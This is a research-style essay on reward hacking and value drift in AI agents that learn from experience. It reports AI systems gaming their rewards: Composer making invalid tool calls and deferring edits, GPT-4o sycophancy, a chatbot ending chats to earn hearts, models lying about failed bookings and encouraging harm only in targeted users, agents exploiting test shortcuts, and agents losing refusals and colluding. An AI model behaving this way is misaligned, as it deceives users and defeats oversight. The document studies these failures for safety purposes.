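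The models used dishonest tactics while they still weren't very good at running the business. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year in the standard version of the test. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark in which agents manage a network of machines, four of the five language models did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock.

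### What grounded metrics are good at

Defenders of grounded rewards can reply that human ratings are even easier to game. A rater may prefer a confident, well-written answer that is wrong, but the wording of an answer has no direct effect on a glucose sensor's reading.

Several of these results support the reply. The sales pitches worked because the audience had only the text to judge by. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chat model without restraint against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true standard. The chat model's true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2, and this kind of training eventually produces nonsense that the small reward model rates highly. By contrast, AlphaProof could train hard against a proof checker because passing the check is very nearly the whole goal. A materials simulator that measures tensile strength may be almost as good a target if strength is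 all the engineer wants.

In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the agents didn't falsify their measurements either. The cars on the motorway did go faster, but average speed left out what mattered to the passengers on the slip road. A grounded metric can protect against false reports about the thing it measures, but it doesn't protect anything it leaves out. Human raters sometimes do better, since someone who watched the traffic for a minute would notice the stationary car without being told to look for it.

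This protection may also weaken as agents improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its models weren't capable enough to manipulate their reward deliberately, and that its findings may not hold for models that are. For example, a sensor on a user's wrist is quite easy to remove, even though it is hard to influence through flattery.

### Staying close to behaviour that people trust

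Laidlaw and colleagues offer a definition of reward hacking that allows for useful but imperfect metrics. It starts from a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving that people find acceptable, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true − its mean) / its standard deviation], with r above 0

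Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. A health agent is therefore hacking its reward if it leaves users worse off than ordinary advice would, but not if it merely improves their health less than it could have. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition, which leaves room for a remedy, as less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use.

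The remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy, by an amount that follows from a theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved. It is 0 if the behaviour hasn't changed and 1 if the situations and actions in the new behaviour are, on average, twice as common as before. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

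The penalty covers the situations the agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. In the diabetes simulation, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time hardly differs from the base policy in any single action, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Training with the usual penalty for chat models, which compares only actions, failed to improve on the base policy in this simulation.

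The table shows median true returns over five training runs, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

In traffic and diabetes, the penalty prevented a disaster and achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic, it also prevented a disaster but achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each environment, and finding it required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The theorem gives a strength to use, but it depends on r, which the developer would have to estimate.

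Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that people have never considered, but keeping an agent close to a base policy penalises unfamiliar behaviour by design. The base policy must also be trustworthy. A health agent could start from ordinary medical advice, but an agent that learned everything from RL, like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, would have no such policy to stay close to. When an agent learns continually, a base policy that stays fixed for years limits how much the agent can improve. If the developer instead moves the base policy forward with each update, many small steps can take the agent far from anything people have approved.

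## Whether human feedback can correct a bad reward in time

A reward that leaves something out does little lasting harm if someone notices and corrects it soon enough. Silver and Sutton say that misaligned rewards "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error", for example through the user ratings in their bi-level scheme.

Human feedback can correct a bad reward in time only if the person giving it can see the harm and the feedback arrives before the harm becomes irreversible. The agent must also be unable to influence the feedback, and the correction must reach the behaviour that caused the harm. If an agent recommends evening runs that a user finds exhausting, the user can say so within a month and get walks instead. The same user may not notice that a recommended supplement is damaging their kidneys until it's too late, and may never complain about an agent that has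 persuaded them to be pleased with it.

### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor already trains models on its users' reactions. It began with Tab, a feature that guesses a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

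0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only when p is above 25 percent. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the loop:

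1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has got worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. It needs to be fast so that the training data comes from the version of the model being trained. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

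The reported gains are modest. In a test against Composer 1.5, a version trained this way made edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, drew 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups from users, and had 10.3 percent shorter delays. How often edits survive is a better measure than a rating because it depends on what programmers did after seeing the code.

Composer also found two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding any training example in which a tool call (a request to read a file or run a command) was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, so that it would avoid a negative reward. Training discouraged honest attempts that failed but didn't penalize invalid calls, so invalid calls became relatively more likely on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues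 don't say how they noticed the problem.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and editing rates would have dropped steeply if nobody had acted. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Tab's reward has a similar feature on purpose, since showing nothing is better than showing a bad guess, but a programmer who has asked Composer for an edit usually wants one.

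These corrections were possible because users typically responded within an hour and programmers can usually undo a bad edit. The engineers could also see how often Composer edited code, and could change the reward and release a new version the same day.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done, so each attempt is in effect a bug report. They are partly right, but Composer was exploiting the reward that Cursor had built from users' behaviour, so more training on that reward would have made both tricks more common. The engineers had to find the loopholes and change the reward, which takes more human work than the bi-level scheme suggests.

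Cognition, another coding company, also relied on people to find faults when it trained a bug-detecting model with the company Applied Compute. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE-Check* that early versions flagged many harmless changes when staff tried them. The reward combined precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) with recall (the share of real bugs that the model reports). The developers changed one setting, which made a small gain in precision worth four times as much as before, relative to a small gain in recall.

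In another round, staff complained about false alarms that the model could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The model had no efficient way to do that, so the developers built tools for it and trained the model again. Adjusting the reward alone could not have provided these tools.

### Longer tasks and harder-to-find faults

As agents do more work in the background, Composer's users may return only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this less frequent feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a complete result. But that judgment doesn't identify the step that went wrong. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward.

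To fix this, Cursor inserts a written hint where the model made the mistake. For example, if the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to its next words, and Cursor trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, at that point only. This makes corrections much more precise, but a person or an automated system has to find the mistake first.

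A model can pass its tests by taking shortcuts that the results don't reveal. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on artificial tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature removed from working software. The model once reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found both shortcuts using AI-based monitoring tools. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk on Cursor's methods, Robinson (2026) adds that agents searched a project's version history and the web for ready-made answers. Cursor removed the history from its evaluations and restricted which sites the agents could reach.

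### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone did.

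The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these doubts and released the model.

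The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

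Five days is quick, and users helped to expose the problem. But the ratings had pushed the model in the wrong direction, because a person can rate a reply within seconds and may need months to discover that it was bad advice. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The later ratings that Silver and Sutton have in mind would be better informed, but the agent would have more time to do harm before they arrived.

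OpenAI could also restore a good earlier version, and it lost far less by doing so than it would have with an agent that learns continually.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

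### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta measured the effect of a similar reward on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, but hearts seemed a sensible target because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model, none trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave.

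Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight hearts received alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts therefore began ending conversations for no reason, and in one example it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

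Heart reactions could not have exposed this fault, because the version that showed it most clearly received the most hearts. Han and colleagues found it by reading conversations and limited it by reducing the weight on hearts. They suggest that a future version could require a high helpfulness score before hearts count. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

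### Models that learn which users to manipulate

A needless goodbye is easy to spot if the model says it to every user. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can also learn to misbehave only with the people who will reward it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained Llama towards replies that got especially good ratings and away from those that got especially bad ones.

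In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asking for therapy wanted approval for behaviour such as drug abuse or theft, and the model learned to encourage it. The model learned to do both within a few rounds.

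It is unrealistic to assume that every therapy user would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even at 2 percent, the model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none of these users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

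The researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75 percent of the data, but this did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that it had worked. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking scenario it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model then began to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The model had lied because users gave bad ratings when they heard about errors, and the filter didn't change that.

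Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed why it gave harmful advice either. When the researchers asked the trained therapy model to reason before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though they hadn't trained it on such reasoning.

The experiment used no real users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some scenarios were unrealistic, particularly one in which people enjoyed a harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly. They found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether training on longer conversations makes manipulation worse.

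Ordinary training reinforced whatever got these models good ratings from vulnerable people, so unlike the agent in Cohen's argument, they didn't need a plan to take control of their reward. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, a follow-up from 2025, suggests that the problem extends beyond one set of scenarios. It reports that a small proportion of biased users was enough to make a model significantly less honest, and that in a separate test, making 1 percent of the training examples misaligned was enough to produce dishonest behaviour.

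### When a small error has a large effect

Correcting a reward in small steps works best if a slightly better reward produces slightly better behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example where this doesn't happen, using rewards that confuse what people want with the steps they take to get it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true may keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

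Their example has three states. An agent in the common state receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. Always moving on gives the best possible average reward per step, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), while staying at the means forever gives the worst, −1.

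Now suppose that the learned reward includes a little of each state's value, meaning the future reward it leads to:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. With ε at 0.01, M at 100 and β at only 3 percent, the figures are as follows, with values measured relative to the common state:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
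|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The means has a high value because the end is one step away. Under the learned reward, an agent that stays at the means gets 1.9 per step, while one that always moves on averages about 1.0 because it spends nearly all its time in the common state. Training therefore favours staying, which earns a true reward of −1 per step when the agent could have earned 0.97.

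Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion above zero produces this worst outcome if ε is small enough and M is large enough. An ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are sufficient.

This is a serious problem for gradual correction. With the figures above, the agent stays at the means for every β from 100 percent down to about 2 percent, and below that it behaves perfectly. A developer who reduced the error a little at a time would see no improvement until it was almost gone. A person who saw that the agent was stuck could fix the reward much faster.

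Learning from human preferences can easily confuse reward with value. People comparing two short clips of behaviour consider where each clip is leading, but the standard method assumes that they judge only the reward within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way, the learned reward matches the value exactly, apart from a constant. The proof assumes that both clips in a comparison show a single step from the same starting point, that the comparisons connect all the states, and that there is unlimited data. Satisfaction ratings are similarly ambiguous, since people are often pleased by progress.

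Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent trained with a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because it kept receiving reward for being close. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts with resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward is high for those first short successes, the therapist may keep repeating them, since a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward.

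The theorem covers only the three-state example, and its definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems when the end is hard to reach repeatedly and an unpleasant means is easy to repeat. They accept that a responsible company would fix the therapist once it saw the problem, but warn that the therapist might then pursue another intermediate goal and need another fix.

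### Which conditions held

| Case | Could users see the harm? | Did feedback arrive in time? | Was feedback beyond the model's influence? | Did the correction reach the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | Partly | Yes, usually within an hour | No | Yes, once engineers changed the reward |
| GPT-4o | Partly, and many liked it | For the product, but perhaps not for every user | No | Yes, by restoring the old version |
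| Meta's chatbot | Partly, but hearts increased | Yes | No | Partly, by reducing the weight on hearts |
| Simulated users | Often not | Not for someone encouraged to take drugs | No | Only in some scenarios |

All of these models could influence their feedback, but Cursor, OpenAI and Meta limited the damage because people looked at something other than the reward: how often Composer edited code, what ChatGPT was telling its users, or how often Meta's chatbot said goodbye. In the booking experiment, the researchers also had an outside check, GPT-4o-mini, but they used it to select the training data, and the model learned a behaviour that the check missed.

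Silver and Sutton's claim therefore holds up best where mistakes are reversible and developers keep some checks separate from training. A personal health agent would be harder to correct because its mistakes could be permanent. If it learned separately for each user, the company would also have far less data for noticing that one person's agent had gone wrong.

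## Whether an agent that keeps learning keeps its values

An agent that keeps learning may lose habits from earlier training, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving users bad news honestly. Value drift is unintended change over time in what an agent aims at or refuses to do. Byrnes expects continued learning to wear away whatever a model absorbed from people. Cohen thinks a bias towards the intended goal could prevent tampering, but that bias would also have to survive further learning.

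Users want an agent to change in many ways. For example, someone who injures a knee wants the health agent to stop suggesting runs. But if the agent stops warning users about overtraining because those who heed the warnings log fewer steps, it has drifted. Both changes might raise the reward, so a higher reward doesn't show which kind of change occurred. The difference is whether the user and the developer would still approve if someone explained what had changed and why. Their approval is hard to measure, so most experiments count how often an agent refuses or carries out harmful requests. These counts miss other kinds of drift, since an agent that still refuses to write malware may have started flattering its user.

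### How harmless training overwrites caution

A network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so an update meant for one can alter another. Let L_task be the loss (the error) on what the agent is learning now, and L_safe the loss on a behaviour people want it to keep. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. If training takes a small step of size η down the task gradient, the safety loss changes by about:

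change in L_safe ≈ −η × (∇L_task · ∇L_safe)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The update also improves safety if this sum is positive and makes it worse if the sum is negative, even if the training data is harmless.

Suppose the health agent scores its readiness to recommend hard exercise from 0 to 10. The score is a for healthy users and a + b for users with chest pain, so b holds the agent's caution. The right scores are 10 for healthy users and 0 for those with chest pain, and each loss is half the squared error. At release, a is 6 and b is −5:

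| | Loss | Gradient (for a, for b) |
|---|---|---|
| Task: healthy users | (6 − 10)²/2 = 8 | (−4, 0) |
| Safety: users with chest pain | (6 − 5)²/2 = 0.5 | (1, 1) |

The inner product is −4, so the formula predicts that a step of 0.1 will raise the safety loss by 0.4. The step moves a from 6 to 6.4, which lowers the task loss to 6.48 and raises the safety loss to 0.98. The rise is slightly larger than predicted because the formula ignores curvature.

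If the agent keeps training on healthy users alone, a reaches 10 while b stays at −5, and the agent's score for a user with chest pain rises to 5. Nothing in the data supported recommending exercise to such a user. The two goals were compatible, since setting b to −10 would have satisfied both. Training didn't change b because none of the users had chest pain.

Perfect safety at release wouldn't prevent this. If b started at −6, the safety loss and its gradient would both be zero, so the formula would predict no change. But the loss can't fall below zero, so any change would increase it, and the gradient would no longer be zero after the first step.

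The obvious remedy is to mix in some users with chest pain. But reusing old examples can mean keeping raw data, and Chen and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns, which would be serious for medical conversations. Mixing in old examples may also not be enough. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) say in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety through later training, and they partly blame stock refusals. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". In another test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests that it was learning a string of words and very little about why the request was harmful.

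They also trained models to explain what was wrong with each request. Mistral-7B trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 24 percent of test prompts after safety training and 87 percent after further, harmless training. With explanations, the figures were 11 and 70 percent, so explanations helped, but later training still removed most of the protection.

### When a scruple costs reward

In the chest-pain example, the task reward was indifferent to the agent's caution. An agent may also drift because it earns more without a scruple. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out what RL does in theory when a penalty of strength β holds a model near its starting policy. The best policy reweights each way of answering by how often it succeeds:

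new probability ∝ old probability × e^(success rate / β)

Suppose a sales agent is honest in 90 percent of its pitches and exaggerates in the rest. Honest pitches succeed half the time and exaggerated ones 80 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds of exaggeration relative to honesty rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the honest share falls from 90 percent to 31 percent. If both kinds of pitch succeeded equally often, the honest share would stay at 90 percent.

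In this model, RL therefore preserves a scruple if the reward doesn't depend on it and erodes the scruple if it lowers the reward. A program that checks mathematics answers gives the same reward whether or not the agent would refuse to write hate speech. Many of the rewards Silver and Sutton list, such as sales and likes, are harder to separate from conduct. El and Zou found that models made more false claims after being trained to win customers, as this would predict.

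### Agents that set their own lessons

An agent that writes its own training tasks adds another difficulty, because no developer chooses what it practises. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of training, along with changes to an agent's memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to produce an answer).

In Absolute-Zero, one of the systems they tested, a single model writes coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. All the versions tested, built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training with 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The problems the models wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful. As with the health agent whose users were all healthy, a model that sets itself coding problems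 gets no practice at refusing.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it recently failed at, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. An extra round of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

Changing the memory or the workflow had larger effects, even though the model's weights stayed the same. In the table, attack success is the share of requests for malicious code that the agent fulfilled.

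| What changed | Underlying model | Refusals, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

In the workflow experiment, a program searched for 20 rounds for the workflow that scored best on ordinary coding problems. The workflow it selected made three separate attempts and combined them in a step that favoured the most detailed one. Favouring detail is sensible for ordinary code, but when somebody asks for malware, the most detailed attempt is often the most harmful. Telling the model to consider safety when it combined the attempts reduced attack success only to 77.5 percent.

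Agents can also be careless with tools. When agents built on eight leading models wrote a tool for one task and reused it in another where security mattered, the result was unsafe in an average of 65.5 percent of cases. When agents could adopt software containing hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7 percent of the time, although an instruction to check for danger raised this to 69 percent. These agents were careless from the start, so the results don't show that any values had changed.

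### Drift with the weights unchanged

The coding agent in the first row of the table spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that worked. With those notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat the notes as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent, which recovered about a quarter of the drop.

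The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked some action to good ratings. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had pleased earlier patients. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 percent of the cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to encourage this mistake, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it would happen in real use.

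In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They filled the memories of seven models with experience from harmless tasks alone, then gave the agents harmful tasks. Attack success rose for every model on all three tests. On the browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer prompt didn't cause the increase. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate rose to 51 percent with memories, but only to 38 percent with extra instructions of the same length instead.

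A memory of completed tasks contains many examples of acting and none of declining to act. Retrieving more of these memories at once made GPT-4o less safe. However, some of the increase in unsafe behavior reflects improved skill. In the household tests, 39 percent of the cases in which Claude became unsafe happened mainly because the memories corrected the format of its output. Claude had previously failed at those harmful tasks because of formatting errors.

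When the researchers also stored refusals of harmful tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety never returned to its starting level.

These memories were by-products of normal work. Attackers can also plant memories, and *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that tries to identify the responsible memory while the agent is running. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends keeping stored memories few, reviewable and revocable, but notes that existing findings don't establish how common such failures are in deployed systems.

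### The alignment tipping process

Experience can override a preference that developers have deliberately trained. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The model lost 0.7 for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. Using the tool therefore usually lowered the total reward by 0.5 on easy problems. On hard problems, it increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

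The researchers then showed the models a record of easy problems before giving them hard ones:

| Model | Tool use with no record | Tool use after five easy problems | Accuracy with no record | Accuracy after five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on preferences | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with RL | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
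| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

After five easy problems, both specially trained models were less accurate than the untrained one. Tool use is not really a moral value, but the experiment shows how quickly recent rewards can override a trained preference. The RL-trained model's tool use fell a little after each easy problem, so "tipping" is a slightly misleading word for this gradual decline.

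It suits the collusion experiment better. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each chose whether to collude. In one version, colluders' money grew by 20 percent if at least four colluded and shrank by 20 percent otherwise, while the others' money didn't change. RL training against collusion had cut the initial collusion rate from 77 to 36 percent. But in one run with RL-trained models, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion nearly died out. So whether the effect of the training lasted depended on whether early collusion was profitable.

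The effects of training lasted better in a bargaining game. Over six rounds, a model trained on preferences kept to its assigned role, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly departed from theirs.

### Evidence that RL forgets less than imitation

Silver and Sutton can point to evidence that RL erases comparatively little of what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either RL or imitation of correct answers to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with RL kept far more of their old abilities.

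Forgetting depended closely on how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence:

KL = average of log(old probability / new probability), over the old model's answers

Suppose a model divides its answers equally between two correct ones. If training changes the split to 60/40, the KL divergence is 0.02, and if it changes the split to 90/10, it is 0.51. RL tends to make smaller changes because it samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Imitation pulls the model towards the answers the trainer supplied, even if its own were equally good.

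Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. It answered with a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even input, and any odd digit for an odd one. When they trained the network to imitate data that stayed as close as possible to its existing answers, it forgot even less than it did with RL. So the advantage comes from staying close to the starting point, and RL is one way of doing that.

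Their tests covered abilities such as coding and general knowledge, and none of them measured refusals. Cho and colleagues did measure safety, using Qwen2.5 models trained mostly on mathematics. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average after RL with checkable rewards and rose by 25 points after imitation training. The average for RL hides a difference between the starting models, which appears in the results for their largest set of harmful prompts:

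| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 14.9% and 17.1% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

Where a cell has two figures, they come from two separately trained models. The improvement came from a mathematics model that was very unsafe to begin with, while the safer models became slightly worse. RL still did much less damage than imitation.

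This is hard to reconcile with the steady decline in Absolute-Zero, which also used RL with checkable rewards. One possible reason for the difference is that Absolute-Zero generated its own problems, whereas Cho and colleagues used existing ones and stopped training early. Neither team tested whether these differences mattered. Both sets of experiments were also very short compared with the years of learning Silver and Sutton have in mind.

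### Whether good habits become harder to undo

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) gives a more hopeful account of long experience. It models an agent that must often choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice in each kind of situation, and chooses in roughly those proportions. If people supply the rewards, the agent comes to make the trade-offs they reward, which the paper calls socialisation.

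Suppose people have rewarded the agent for following a rule 100 times out of 100, and a developer then trains it in a setting that rewards only the task. Leaving aside its initial assumptions, the agent needs 100 of these new experiences before it breaks the rule half the time. After 1,000 experiences with people, it would need 1,000. The number of experiences needed to reverse socialisation therefore grows in proportion to the number that produced it.

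But violations begin well before that. After ten task-only experiences, the first agent breaks the rule about 9 percent of the time (10 out of 110) and the more experienced one about 1 percent, which is still too often if one violation could be fatal. The protection also depends on the agent remembering everything. If it remembered only its latest 100 experiences, 100 task-only ones would erase its socialisation, however long that had lasted.

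Neural networks don't keep such counts, and catastrophic forgetting makes them look more like the agent with limited memory. In Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small networks, keeping old experience seemed to matter, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. An environment that rewards bad conduct would socialise an agent into it just as thoroughly as one that rewards good conduct would socialise it into good conduct.

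They also consider building in some rules as absolute prohibitions. Later experience can't erode a prohibition, so it makes sense where a single violation would be disastrous, but experience also can't correct it if it turns out to be mistaken.

### Values that ought to change

An agent can also hold too firmly to what it learned. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model personal assistants that learn their users' values and, by acting on them persuasively, pull users back towards the values they used to hold. Users also learn from the world around them. Without random changes and the influence of friends, the model's update rules are:

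assistant's picture moves by λ × (user's values − assistant's picture)

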